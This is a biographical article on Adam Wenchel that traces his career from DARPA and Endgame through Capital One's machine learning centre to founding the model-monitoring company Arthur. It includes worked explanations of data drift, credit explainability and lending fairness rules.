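# Adam Wenchel: from security startups and Capital One to Arthur AI

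## Early work at DARPA, in startups and at Endgame, to 2014

Adam Wenchel is an American computer scientist and entrepreneur, and the co-founder and chief executive of Arthur, a New York company that sells software for monitoring AI systems. Arthur began with machine learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from example data. Model monitoring is the continuous measurement of a model in production, meaning in real use (for instance, deciding on loan applications), to detect errors, changes and unfair results. In *Adventures in AI* (2025), a profile published by the University of Maryland, his old university, Wenchel described the aim as making sure that AI systems are "saying the right thing and making good decisions". He was still chief executive in September 2026, according to AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026).

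Arthur came about two decades into Wenchel's career. Up to 2014, he worked at a defence research agency, then at four small companies, and then at Endgame, a security contractor that was trying to repair its bad reputation. The public record of those years is thin, consisting mainly of the university profile, one Endgame press release and a few remarks in interviews. Nearly all of it comes from Wenchel or from organisations with a reason to present him well.

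### Maryland and DARPA

Wenchel earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Maryland in 1999. He had programmed an Atari 800 home computer in the 1980s, and he told the university that its campus radio station broadened his interest in technology. The station's 10-watt transmitter reached about a mile around the campus. As a freshman, Wenchel had some help setting up a server to stream the broadcast online, and he counts the station among the first at Maryland to do so. He values the computer science department's grounding in fundamentals, which he says lets its graduates adapt to new trends.

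Wenchel came to AI in his final year of university, when he followed one of his professors, James Hendler, to DARPA, the US defence research agency, for an independent study. Hendler had become a programme manager there. DARPA mostly pays universities and companies to do research, and its programme managers choose and direct the work. Wenchel stayed on after he graduated. AI was not a fashionable subject at the time. "I just found it intellectually interesting," Wenchel said in 2025, adding that he would have been shocked to hear it would become the hottest technology in the world. He was speaking 25 years later, and no statement he made about AI while at DARPA has been found.

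No known source records which project Wenchel worked on, and the profile only links him to Hendler. Hendler's own programmes are better documented and give an idea of the research around him. *Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) & DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML)*, a set of slides from June 2000 (Hendler, 2000), describes two of them. Both concerned software agents, programs meant to accept a loosely stated task, fetch the information it needed, solve simple problems and act on the user's behalf. These long predate the agents that companies now build on language models, but the concerns about them sound current. Agents from different developers could not cooperate usefully, and nobody had adequate methods for stopping a large mixed population of them from clogging networks, wasting resources, shutting systems down or opening security holes. CoABS was meant to find ways of controlling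 and coordinating such populations safely. Its research ranged from models of cooperation and competition between agents to rules for creating, deleting and distributing them across a network. It also included machine learning, but only as one of several components, alongside planning and scheduling.

DAML addressed a different problem. Web pages were written for people, and programs could not reliably tell what the information on them meant. Hendler proposed a markup language, built on the web standard XML, that people could use to annotate pages for machines. The programme became an early funder of the Semantic Web, the project of making the web's content understandable to software. DAML grew out of the earlier CoABS programme. If Wenchel worked on either, his dates make CoABS more likely, but neither he nor Hendler has said so.

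The University of Maryland's profile says that Wenchel worked at DARPA for two more years after graduating and then joined a startup in 2000, but two years after his 1999 degree would be 2001. In *Message from Jim Hendler*, Hendler (2001) marked his last official day at the agency in September 2001 and looked back on about three years of work there, so he arrived in about 1998. Wenchel could therefore have joined him as a senior, in the academic year before the 1999 graduation. In an interview with Work-Bench (2023), a venture capital firm that had invested in Arthur, Wenchel said that he started at DARPA just as he was finishing his degree and left for the startup world "after a couple of years". The simplest reading is that he spent about two years at DARPA in all, from his senior year into 2000, and that the profile wrongly places both years after graduation. The profile could also have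 the wrong date for the startup, or the two jobs could have overlapped.

### Four startups

The startup was HeyMax Interactive, which worked on social networking technology. It asked Wenchel, then 24, to lead its software development, and the dot-com boom made the offer hard to refuse. "I thought it would be a cool adventure," he told the University of Maryland. Wenchel says HeyMax failed, but not when or why. He credits the experience with getting him hooked on building companies and technology from scratch.

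For the thirteen years that followed, the sources supply an order of employers and almost no dates. The university lists Govolution, Positive Development and Everfi, in that sequence. More detail comes from the press release with which Endgame announced his appointment in October 2013:

- At Govolution he was senior vice president of engineering and, in the release's words, built "the first enterprise payments platform". The release does not make clear whether this was the first such platform anywhere or only the first that Govolution had. The second is a much smaller claim, and no independent source supports the larger one.
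- At Positive Development he was "Principal and Founder". The release leaves out what the firm did.
- At Everfi, an education technology company, he was chief technology officer. This is the most senior post on the list and also one of the least described: neither the release nor the profile mentions a product he built there, the size of his team or the years he served.

It is unclear whether Wenchel's first company was Positive Development or Anax Security, which he launched in 2014. The University of Maryland calls Anax his first. Wenchel's own count agrees, since he told Work-Bench that Arthur was his second startup and that he had worked at a large enterprise between the two. That fits Anax and Capital One but excludes Positive Development. Yet a 2013 Endgame release, issued before Anax existed, named him as the founder of Positive Development, and its biographical details presumably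 came from him.

The two accounts may both be true. "Principal" is a common title in consulting, and the founder of a small consultancy may well not consider it a startup, which usually implies a product and outside investors. But no source says that Positive Development was a consultancy, and the university includes it among the "other startups" where Wenchel led design and engineering. He also told the university that he had been a focused entrepreneur for "at least the last 15-plus years", which dates back to 2010 or earlier, well before Anax. The available evidence suggests that he founded something called Positive Development but counts Anax as his first company.

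A pitch deck from Arthur AI credits Wenchel with "20 years AI experience, starting at DARPA", and he told Work-Bench in 2023 that he had been in AI for over 20 years. Both figures count every year since the late 1990s. But for the years between HeyMax and Endgame, the sources describe software development, a payments platform and a job as technology chief at an education company, and none of them mentions AI. He may have used AI in some of those jobs, but his only documented AI work before 2013 was at DARPA.

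### Endgame

Endgame was the first security company on Wenchel's record. Christopher Rouland, Daniel Ingevaldson, David Miles and Ray Gazaway founded it in 2008. Rouland and other early executives came from Internet Security Systems, an established security firm. In October 2010 Endgame raised $29 million from investors that included Bessemer Venture Partners and Kleiner Perkins. The products it advertised were defensive. One was a web-based service for detecting malicious software. Another rated the reputation of internet addresses so that customers could spot traffic from suspect machines. In February 2011 Hewlett-Packard and IBM agreed to use these ratings in their own security services.

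Endgame also had a business that it did not advertise. *Inside Endgame* (2014), by the *Forbes* journalist Andy Greenberg, reported that the company's hackers had for years built and sold zero-day exploits. These are pieces of malicious code that take advantage of software flaws nobody has previously identified, so the software's maker has had no time to fix them. Endgame was a contractor to military and intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), and for millions of dollars it offered ways into software from companies such as Microsoft, Cisco and IBM. IBM was also an Endgame partner. The trade troubled people outside the agencies because an exploit keeps its value only while the flaw stays unrepaired. The seller therefore has a reason not to warn the software's maker, which leaves everyone else who runs the software exposed.

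Endgame's secrecy ended in the same month as the Hewlett-Packard and IBM deals, when leaked emails it had sent to HBGary, another security company, revealed that it sold zero-days. By the time Greenberg wrote about it, Endgame was "perhaps the most controversial name" in Washington's cybersecurity contracting and was known as "the Blackwater of hacking", after the private military company.

In December 2012 Nathaniel Fick replaced Rouland as chief executive. Fick was a former Marine officer who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan and then run the Center for a New American Security, a defence policy institute in Washington. According to Greenberg, Fick's first move was to take Endgame out of the exploit trade. "The exploit business is a crummy business to be in," Fick said, citing commercial sense, the firm's reputation and his own feelings. This was his own account of his motives, and he gave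 it while courting commercial customers, who would not want to buy protection from a seller of break-in tools. The market for defensive products was also far larger.

Endgame raised another $23 million in March 2013, in a round led by Paladin Capital Group. It said it would use the money to grow its business with federal customers and expand into the commercial market. Kenneth Minihan, a former NSA director and a managing director at Paladin, joined the board that month.

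Wenchel arrived seven months later as executive vice president of engineering. Endgame's announcement said he would lead technology development, build up the engineering team, and manage the design and development of its "advanced real-time data analytics products". The same release introduced Joann O'Connell, a former investment banker, as vice president of corporate development, to lead that work as Endgame expanded in federal and commercial markets. Fick said he looked forward to building "better, faster, and more effective products" with Wenchel for customers in both markets. The two appointments fit Fick's plan. Endgame had earned part of its income by selling exploits to agencies, and it now needed products it could sell openly and someone to run the engineers who would make them. Wenchel's background in payments and education software suited that need better than it would have suited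 the exploit business.

The release describes the job Endgame hired Wenchel to do, but no later source reports what he built, how many engineers he managed or which products were released under him. Nothing connects him with the company's exploit business. If Fick's first move really was to leave that business, the decision came before Wenchel joined.

In the release, Endgame described itself as a company that "uses data science to bring clarity to the digital domain", and Wenchel said he was thrilled to join engineers "working at the cutting edge of data science". Neither mentioned AI or machine learning. Wenchel's remark is his earliest statement about his field that can be dated to when he made it. Data science can include machine learning, and analysing network data in real time is a natural use for it, but the release does not show that Endgame's products relied on it in 2013.

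The University of Maryland dates the launch of Anax Security to 2014, which suggests that Wenchel stayed at Endgame for little more than a year at most. His exact departure date and his reasons for leaving are undocumented. In October 2014 Endgame announced Jim Tosh as its vice president of engineering, a lower title than Wenchel's. Tosh may have taken over Wenchel's duties, but no known source calls him the successor, and the announcement does not show that the job had been vacant until then.

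Endgame continued in the direction Fick had set. During 2014 it bought Onyxware, a small Florida firm that made mobile security software, and raised another $30 million. It claimed about 100 employees that November, so the engineering team Wenchel had led cannot have been large. By 2019 its main product was endpoint protection, software that guards the individual computers on a network against attack, and its customers included the US military and large businesses. Machine learning had by then become part of its marketing. The company description that Elastic, a maker of search software, published with its agreement to buy Endgame said the product used "advanced machine learning technology" to stop ransomware, phishing and targeted attacks.

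Elastic's purchase of Endgame closed in October 2019. Elastic (2019) put the price at $234 million, mostly in the form of about 2.2 million Elastic shares and the Endgame stock options it took over. About $27 million was cash, which went mainly to repay Endgame's bank debt. Wenchel had left about five years earlier, and neither of Elastic's announcements mentions him.

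## Anax Security and Capital One, from 2014

After Endgame, Wenchel launched Anax Security in 2014. About a year later, Capital One, a large US bank and credit card issuer, bought it. Anax used AI to detect and block cyberattacks, according to the University of Maryland's profile. The startup was based in Washington, DC, and used machine learning for "large-scale defensive cybersecurity", according to a biography from The AI Summit New York, a conference. Both accounts date from years after the sale, and Wenchel is probably their source. No filing, announcement or news report from the time has been found, and the price is unknown. A bank of Capital One's size would not normally have to disclose the price of a small purchase, so the missing price suggests only that Anax was small.

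No known source explains how Anax's software worked, but the general method is well known. A model is trained on records of which computers on a network ordinarily connect to each other, at what hours, and how much data they send. It learns the usual range for each machine and scores new activity by how far it falls outside that range. Suppose a computer in a payroll office normally exchanges 50 megabytes a day with three internal servers, always in working hours, but one night at 3 a.m. it sends 4 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address abroad. The model can flag this even if nobody has seen the same attack before.

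But unusual activity is often innocent. The payroll office may simply have a new backup supplier. MIT News, in an article about another security startup, PatternEx, described "a never-ending stream of false positives" that can take up more of analysts' time than the software saves. If a network logs 10 million events a day and the model wrongly flags one in 10,000, analysts face 1,000 false alarms daily, perhaps with one real attack among them. Software that blocks activity as well as detecting it has to be more accurate still, because every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. Anax's error rates, which would show how well it handled this problem, are not on record.

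### The Center for Machine Learning

At Capital One, Wenchel started machine learning projects in cybersecurity, credit and fraud protection. By December 2017 he was vice president of AI and data innovation and head of the bank's Center for Machine Learning. In *5 Q's for Adam Wenchel*, Joshua New's interview with him for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, Wenchel described the bank's center as "essentially an in-house consultancy and knowledge center". Its staff helped the bank's other divisions build machine learning products and handled training and partnerships.

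Later accounts give him a larger role in creating the Center. The University of Maryland's *Adam Wenchel Served as 2025 CMNS Undergraduate Commencement Keynote Speaker* (2025) credits him with founding and leading it. In the university's profile of the same year, Wenchel said he had started and led Capital One's AI team. He said the team had about 300 developers and was "well ahead of the industry".

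No known publication by the bank confirms the number. When the University of Maryland (2017) announced a partnership with Capital One, it mentioned "several leading machine learning experts" in describing the Center but gave no head count. Zachary Hanif, one of the Center's directors, led several teams working on cybersecurity and financial crime, according to a conference biography (O'Reilly, 2018). An organisation whose directors each run several teams could well have had hundreds of staff, but this does not establish the number. It is also unclear whether Wenchel meant the Center alone or included developers elsewhere in the bank.

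His claim to have been ahead of the industry is harder to test. TWIML's *Advancing Machine Learning at Capital One with Dave Castillo*, a podcast episode with a later head of the Center, covered the bank's move from "lab-based" machine learning to adoption across the company. That suggests adoption was still under way after Wenchel left, though other banks may have been further behind.

### What the bank used machine learning for

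Fraud detection was the use Wenchel discussed most. He told New that the industry had many supervised and unsupervised techniques for it, often used together, which could spot irregularities within milliseconds. To see how the two types differ, suppose a cardholder in Baltimore mostly buys groceries and petrol, and at 3 a.m. somebody uses the card number to order a $900 laptop from a foreign website.

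A supervised model learns from past transactions that people have labelled as fraudulent or genuine. If many earlier frauds involved expensive electronics, foreign sellers and late hours, it might put the probability that the order is fraudulent at 90%. An unsupervised model has no labels, so it compares the order with the habits of the cardholder or similar customers, and finds that the amount, the hour and the seller are all unusual.

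Each approach covers a weakness in the other. The supervised model may miss a new kind of fraud because it has no past examples to learn from. The unsupervised model may catch it, but may also flag the same cardholder's legitimate purchases on a trip to Portugal. A bank that runs both can block an order when both models flag it and text the customer when only one does.

Wenchel also listed work against money laundering, in which criminals pass money through accounts to hide where it came from. Customers used other products directly. Second Look alerted them to renewal charges, monthly service fees and duplicate charges, and Eno, which he described as a gender-neutral chatbot, helped them keep track of their accounts. Wenchel did not explain how much the machine learning contributed or compare it with a fixed rule, which could find many duplicate charges by looking for the same amount at the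 same shop within a few minutes.

TWIML's podcast episode *Data Innovation & AI at Capital One with Adam Wenchel* (4 June 2018) covered the back office, customer service and the shortage of machine learning staff. In Capital One's *Start Your Engines*, an undated article under his name, Wenchel wrote that banks could automate large volumes of routine transactions, which would reduce human error and free staff for other work. He added that banks could analyse call centre conversations for recurring themes and use the results to improve customer care.

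Wenchel's comments in the same article are the closest he is known to have come to anticipating Arthur's business. He warned that a model could work perfectly in the lab and then "get messy" in the real world. He told companies to watch for data drift, a change over time in the data a model receives, which can make the model less accurate even though the model itself hasn't changed. Seasons, the economy and consumer sentiment could all cause it. Some companies were building systems to retrain and redeploy their models automatically. He advised caution, since a fast cycle could have big effects on a business and its customers, and he wanted people to stay involved. He told companies to stay vigilant and keep their data current, but he did not yet propose a separate product to watch for drift.

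### Explaining decisions

In the 2017 interview, Wenchel mainly argued for explainability, the ability to say which factors led a model to a particular decision. Capital One was expanding its use of deep learning, which relies on networks with many layers of calculation, because it expected better results for customers. Wenchel called these models "inherently more opaque" than simpler ones. The bank had to explain their decisions to customers, regulators and its own staff, and ensure that the decisions were free of bias, meaning systematic differences in how a model treats groups of people. Opacity made both harder, so he called explainability an "imperative". He added that a bank should do the right thing, not merely stay within the law.

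Wenchel saw bias as a problem of people as well as technology. He said the team had to anticipate blind spots in its models, and he pointed to the bank's culture of inclusion and to a group of experts working on explainable AI. *Advancing Greater Fairness and Explainability for AI Across the Banking Industry*, an undated article by Capital One researcher Jiahao Chen, supports his account of the explainable AI work. It describes Chen's own paper on the subject and a workshop that the bank's researchers were helping to run.

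Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to a passage reproduced in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the requirement is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to tell applicants what counted against them.

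With a simple additive score, a lender can read the reasons off the numbers. Imagine one that awards points for four factors and requires 60 to pass. One method accepted in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
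|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 22 | 24 | −2 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 6 | 18 | −12 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Income | 13 | 10 | +3 |
| Total | 46 | 62 | −16 |

The main reason for refusal is the share of the credit limit in use, followed by time in the current job. The lender can put both in the letter and does not have to explain why either matters.

Suppose a deep network receives the same four facts and produces a score of 0.38, when the lender requires 0.50. The network doesn't assign points to each factor, because its layers combine the facts repeatedly before producing the score. An analyst can still change the facts and see how the score responds. Giving the applicant a typical share of credit in use raises the score to 0.45, and giving them a typical time in the job instead raises it to 0.44. Making both changes raises it to 0.71. The changes add 0.07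 and 0.06 separately, but 0.33 together. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination, and the network has no rule for dividing it between the two factors.

One method for making the division is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It averages each factor's effect over every order in which the changes could happen. Here it would assign 0.17 to credit use and 0.16 to time in the job. That is a reasonable convention, but the ranking of two such close results could easily change if the analyst compared the applicant with a different "typical" one. The bank therefore has to defend its method of explanation as well as its model.

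Wenchel clearly stated a concern that the industry already shared. Weng (2017), who worked at the lender Affirm, wrote that she studied the subject partly because the company's model had to give reasons whenever it rejected a loan application. American Banker's *Can AI’s ‘black box’ problem be solved?* described banks as unable to run an AI model until they could show executives and regulators that it was fair, safe and explainable.

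It was also a statement by a bank executive about his own bank. The interview contains no figures for fraud caught or customers wrongly stopped, no test for bias, and no example of a deep learning decision that Capital One had explained. He named detecting fraud, double swipes and money laundering as uses of deep learning, but not lending, where the duty to give reasons applies most plainly. The AI Summit biography does say he helped bring "AI observability, fairness, and explainability" to credit at the bank, but it was written when he was selling those things at Arthur.

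Lenders' duty to give reasons remains in force. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two that directly concerned this duty. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed refusals based on complex algorithms. A second CFPB circular (2023) addressed whether lenders using AI could rely on the checklist in the agency's sample notices even when the listed reasons were inaccurate. The withdrawal left the regulation in place, and the commentary, as of August 2026, still requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe" the factors a lender actually scored, so an inaccurate reason from a checklist would not comply.

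Another change in 2026 affected the other half of Wenchel's argument, about bias. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* summarises a new rule that covers three subjects, but not the notice of refusal. The most relevant here is disparate impact, the principle that a lending practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule expressly eliminated this test from 21 July 2026. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still produce unequal effects through other data, so the change removes one legal reason for lenders to look for them.

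Two organisations, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations, sued on 29 October 2026 to stop the changes. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) is an account of the suit from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. A lender must still tell applicants why its model refused them, but unless the suit succeeds, the regulation no longer treats unequal results alone as a violation.

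### The University of Maryland and departure from the bank

In 2017 Wenchel became chair of the University of Maryland's Computer Science Advisory Board, a group of technology leaders who advise the department where he had studied. That December Capital One announced a $3 million gift to the university. $2.1 million endowed a professorship in computer science, and the other $900,000 supported research and teaching in machine learning, data analytics and cybersecurity. The bank also agreed to open a 7,500-square-foot innovation lab near the campus. Marselas, in *Alumni Spotlight*, credits Wenchel with negotiating the lab and securing the gift. The department's interim chair, Larry Davis, thanked "Capital One and Adam Wenchel" in the announcement, which supports this account. Wenchel was advising the department while representing one of its donors. He has been open about this, telling the university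 that he got involved on Capital One's behalf.

Maryland Today's *Capital One Tech Incubator Opens in Diamondback Garage* reports that the lab opened on 20 November. The year was probably 2018, since the December 2017 announcement described the opening as still to come. If so, Wenchel had already left the bank.

The TWIML podcast introduced Wenchel as a Capital One vice president in June 2018. On 5 November, the University of Maryland (2018) published a statement from the advisory board that listed him as its chair and as chief executive of Arthur AI. He therefore left Capital One between about June and early November 2018, allowing for some delay between the podcast's recording and its release. The university's later biography dates Arthur's launch to 2019, but he was already using the title of chief executive in 2018. Some of his Capital One colleagues joined him at Arthur.

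## Founding Arthur to monitor machine learning models, 2018 to 2022

Wenchel traces Arthur to a problem he met at Capital One. A machine learning model could pass its tests, go into production and then get worse without anyone noticing. He could find no product that dealt with this, and "it kept me awake at night", he told AlleyWatch in a September 2022 interview, *Arthur Raises $42M*. It astounded him that companies had relied on statistical models for more than 20 years without monitoring them, even though they had tools to monitor their networks, trading floors and power plants.

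Because there was nothing to buy, his team apparently built its own system. Mike Volpi, a partner at the venture capital firm Index Ventures, wrote in *Un-biasing AI Machines* that Capital One used machine learning to judge customers' creditworthiness and had to meet complex regulatory requirements, so Wenchel's team wrote software to check the bank's models for bias and other failures. Volpi had invested in Arthur and was repeating a founder's story, and no known Capital One publication describes the software. But Wenchel had already warned about data drift in his article for the bank, so he was probably worried about such failures before he had a product to sell.

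### How an unchanged model gets worse

Data drift is one cause. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict who will repay a loan. It errs on 5% of salaried applicants and 15% of self-employed ones, whose incomes are harder to forecast. When the lender tests the model, 20% of applicants are self-employed, so the total error is:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

Then salaried jobs become scarce, and the self-employed share doubles to 40%:

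0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%

The model now gets 900 of every 10,000 predictions wrong, up from 700. Its error rate for each kind of applicant hasn't changed, but a larger share of applicants are now of the kinds it gets wrong more often.

A model can also fail when the mix of applicants stays the same but the link between their details and their behaviour changes, which data scientists call concept drift. Suppose the self-employed remain at 20% of applicants, but a pandemic shuts many of their businesses and the model's error rate for them rises from 15% to 25%. Total error again reaches 9%, but this time the applications look the same as before.

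A lender can check a model by comparing its predictions with what borrowers actually did, but this takes years, because somebody who takes out a five-year loan today may not default until the fourth year. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Input data arrives with every application, so a lender that monitors it can spot a jump in self-employed applicants within weeks.

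Credit modellers often measure such a jump with the population stability index. For each category of applicant, they subtract the old share from the new and multiply the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then add up the results. In the first example, the self-employed contribute 0.2 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.14, and the salaried contribute −0.2 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about 0.06, for a total of about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 needs no action and one over 0.25 warrants a serious review, so this lender should look into the change.

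The index measures how much the applicants have changed, not how many more mistakes the model is making. In the pandemic example it would stay at zero, so the lender would need some early sign of the outcome, such as missed payments in the first few months.

The pandemic gave Wenchel a sales argument. In a December 2020 AlleyWatch interview, *Arthur Raises $15M for its AI Monitoring Solution*, he said the shift in consumer habits had "wreaked havoc" on many models trained on historical data, and that demand for Arthur's product had risen dramatically.

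### The first product

When Arthur launched publicly in December 2019, Wenchel called it "an AI monitoring and explainability company" (Glover, 2019, *AI Monitoring Platform Arthur Launches With $3.3M in Seed Funding*). He compared it to New Relic and Datadog (Baker, 2019, *Machine Learning Model Performance Company Arthur Raises $3.3 Million*). Engineers use those companies' software to check whether websites and servers are working properly, and Arthur's software did the same for machine learning models.

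A year later, in Arthur's *We've Just Raised Our Series A, and the Journey is Just Beginning*, Wenchel listed performance monitoring, bias detection, alerts and an explanation for each prediction, and promised help with data drift. For the invented lender, performance monitoring would mean tracking the 7% error rate as outcomes came in. Drift monitoring would mean tracking the share of self-employed applicants, and the lender could set an alert for when it passed, say, 30%. Bias detection would split the results by group, showing the gap between 5% and 15% that is not visible in the overall rate. The lender could also compare error rates for men and women or for older and younger applicants.

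Explanations matter because two people can get the same prediction for different reasons. In a 2022 interview with TechCrunch, Wenchel gave the example of high blood pressure. One patient may have it because of diet, which the patient can change, and another because of heredity, which may call for medication. If a doctor is told only that the model rates both as high risk, the doctor can't tell how to treat either patient.

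Wenchel told AlleyWatch that Arthur's tools allowed more customisation than those of the big cloud providers, but he was selling the product and offered no test to support the comparison. Arthur's dashboard brought together models running on Amazon's cloud, on Microsoft's and in a customer's own data centre. Customers could use the software as an online service or install it on their own machines.

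TechCrunch reported in 2022 that Arthur had added explainability and bias mitigation since its launch. Wenchel had already included explainability in the company's description of itself in 2019, but bias mitigation does seem to have been new. The early product detected unequal results, and by 2022 Arthur was also working on ways to correct them automatically.

### When Arthur began

In a press release of 9 December 2020 about a funding round, Arthur (2020) gave 2018 as its founding year. In the company's post on the same round, Wenchel wrote that he and his colleagues had founded it "two years ago". The best evidence is the Maryland advisory board's statement of November 2018, which already listed him as the company's chief executive.

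Several other sources give 2019, including the University of Maryland's later profile. TechCrunch wrote that Arthur "launched in 2019", which is correct for the public launch. The Org's *Adam Wenchel*, an entry in a directory of company staff, gives March 2019 as his start date, and The Org's *John Dickerson* gives the same month for Wenchel's co-founder. The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, introduced Wenchel as having founded the company "back in 2019, before GPT-2 existed". OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model, in February 2019, so that description can be correct only if he founded Arthur in the first weeks of the year.

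The founders may have begun working on Arthur full time in March 2019. Wenchel told AlleyWatch that they paid their own way for the first six months and were "accidentally profitable". Their seed round, a startup's first substantial money from investors, closed in August 2019, six months after February. But he may have been counting from 2018, with some of the investors' money arriving before the round closed. Volpi's recollection is little help, because he wrote in December 2020 that Index had joined the seed round "two years ago", which would be eight months before it closed.

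Arthur was founded in 2018, since it already had a name and a chief executive that November, though no incorporation record has been found to confirm this. It launched publicly on 11 December 2019.

### The founders

The list of founders changed within a year. Homebrew (2019), an early investor, quoted the launch post in which Wenchel named John Dickerson, Liz O'Sullivan and Priscilla Alexander as his co-founders. In a December 2020 press release, Arthur named Dickerson, O'Sullivan and Keegan Hines instead, leaving out Alexander. Wenchel also wrote in a post that month that Hines had started the company with him.

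Volpi of Index Ventures gave a different account on the same day as the press release. He wrote that Wenchel had started the company with Dickerson, and he counted Hines among the "critical hires" made since the seed round. Volpi was the lead investor and had no obvious reason to play down Hines's role. His account also explains why Hines was missing from the 2019 list. Startups sometimes give the title of co-founder to an important early recruit.

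In 2020 Wenchel referred to a "little founding team of five". The two lists together contain five people, and a pitch deck from Arthur AI shows the same five as the company's leaders. He may have meant all of them, though he did not name the fifth. On this evidence Dickerson and O'Sullivan were certainly founders, and Wenchel counted Alexander as one at the launch. The company calls Hines a founder, but he may have arrived later. The reason Arthur dropped Alexander's name is not on record.

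Dickerson became Arthur's chief scientist and brought research experience to the company. He had joined the University of Maryland's computer science faculty in 2016 after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. He later took leave from the university, where, according to The Org, he led a lab of more than 12 researchers and had led or co-led projects with over $10 million in funding. The investor Work-Bench singled out his work on kidney exchanges in *Bringing Trust and Transparency To ML*. These programmes swap donors between patients whose willing donors have incompatible kidneys. An algorithm that arranges as many transplants as possible may keep passing over patients who are hard to match, so its designers have to decide how much efficiency to give up for fairness. A lender faces a similar choice when it adjusts its model to treat groups more equally.

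O'Sullivan ran the commercial side. She had been head of partnerships and customer success at Clarifai, an image recognition company, and was a public advocate of responsible AI. Alexander and Hines both came from Capital One's Center for Machine Learning. Alexander, a director there, had earlier led engineering at the education software company Learning Objects, and he became Arthur's vice president of engineering. Hines, who had directed the Center's AI research and held a doctorate in computational neuroscience from the University of Texas, became vice president of machine learning. Three of the five had worked on machine learning at Capital One, which gave Arthur close knowledge of banks as customers.

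### Money, customers and growth

Arthur raised $60.3 million in three rounds by September 2022.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Led by | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | December 2019 | $3.3 million | Work-Bench and Index Ventures | 10 |
| Series A | December 2020 | $15 million | Index Ventures | 17 |
| Series B | September 2022 | $42 million | Acrew Capital and Greycroft | 55 |

The seed investors also included Homebrew and AME Ventures, Yahoo co-founder Jerry Yang's firm. Wenchel told TechCrunch that the $42 million was the largest investment yet in a machine learning monitoring startup. Raising it was harder than raising money in 2020, when investors "were calling every five minutes" to ask whether he was ready. This time he had to meet with a dozen investors. Theresia Gouw of Acrew joined the board.

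In 2019, Work-Bench named the US Air Force and Harvard as Arthur customers. By the end of 2020, AlleyWatch had also named Humana, a large health insurer; Bloomberg, a financial information company; and Truebill, a personal finance startup. In Arthur's press release, Truebill's vice president for data, Chris Poirer, said without giving figures that his team could spot problems early and diagnose them easily.

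In December 2020, Arthur said its revenue had risen 300%, or quadrupled, in six months, but it did not publish the starting amount. The company had 17 employees, so one or two large contracts might have accounted for that growth.

In 2022 Arthur said that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had grown by an average of 58% over the last four quarters. This could mean 58% growth in each quarter, which would multiply it about sixfold in a year, or a yearly rate of 58%. Neither TechCrunch nor AlleyWatch explained which was meant, and their wording is so similar that they amount to one source.

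AlleyWatch also reported that a financial services client had cut operating expenses by $30 million and gained $100 million in revenue from its models by using Arthur. These figures presumably came from Arthur too. Neither the client's name nor the method of calculation is public, and showing how much of the $130 million was due to Arthur would require a comparison with similar models that it did not monitor.

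### Fairness and regulation

Lending remained central to Wenchel's public statements. He gave an interview to FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies technology in financial services, about how regulation affects AI models for underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms) and about the need for explainability and fairness. According to FinRegLab's *Podcasts & Webinars*, the interview was recorded before the organisation announced a study of machine learning in underwriting. The one-line published summary does not give his arguments. Arthur later took part in the study, and FinRegLab thanked it and six other companies in *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023).

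Wenchel told AlleyWatch in 2020 that regulated industries such as healthcare and finance were early adopters of monitoring, so regulation was good for Arthur's business. He also called algorithmic bias and data drift "unavoidable". If he was right, a lender could not rely on testing a model once before release and would have to keep checking it, which is the service Arthur sold. He told TechCrunch that a diverse research team could help keep bias out of Arthur's own software.

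In 2022 Wenchel sat on a FinRegLab panel that discussed explainability. Fiddler's *FinRegLab 2022* describes the dispute as a choice between models that people can interpret directly and separate tools that diagnose a complex model's decisions afterwards. Another panellist, Scott Zoldi of the credit scoring company FICO, had discussed "The Case for Interpretable Models in Credit Underwriting" on a FinRegLab podcast. Arthur had a stake in the outcome because it sold explanations for "black box" models. A bank that used only simple scores would need them less, though its scores could still drift.

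Monitoring software can measure a model's bias, but its users have the harder task of deciding which standard of fairness to apply. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, and it would be fair in the sense that everyone who would repay gets a loan, whichever group they belong to. But group B's approval rate would be only 62.5% of group A's. Under the "80% rule", a rough test from US employment law, a ratio below 80% is a sign of possible discrimination. To reach 80%, the lender would have to approve 14 people in group B who would default, or refuse 18 in group A who would repay.

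Wenchel left that decision to the customer. He told TechCrunch that Arthur had developed ways to adjust a model's outputs automatically to meet "whatever fairness constraints the customers want to achieve". That is reasonable for a software company, but it does not help a customer who is unsure which constraints to choose. The adjustment could also cause legal trouble in lending. A lender that used a lower cut-off for one racial group would be treating applicants differently because of race, which US law calls disparate treatment and forbids. Wenchel did not say how Arthur's method avoided this.

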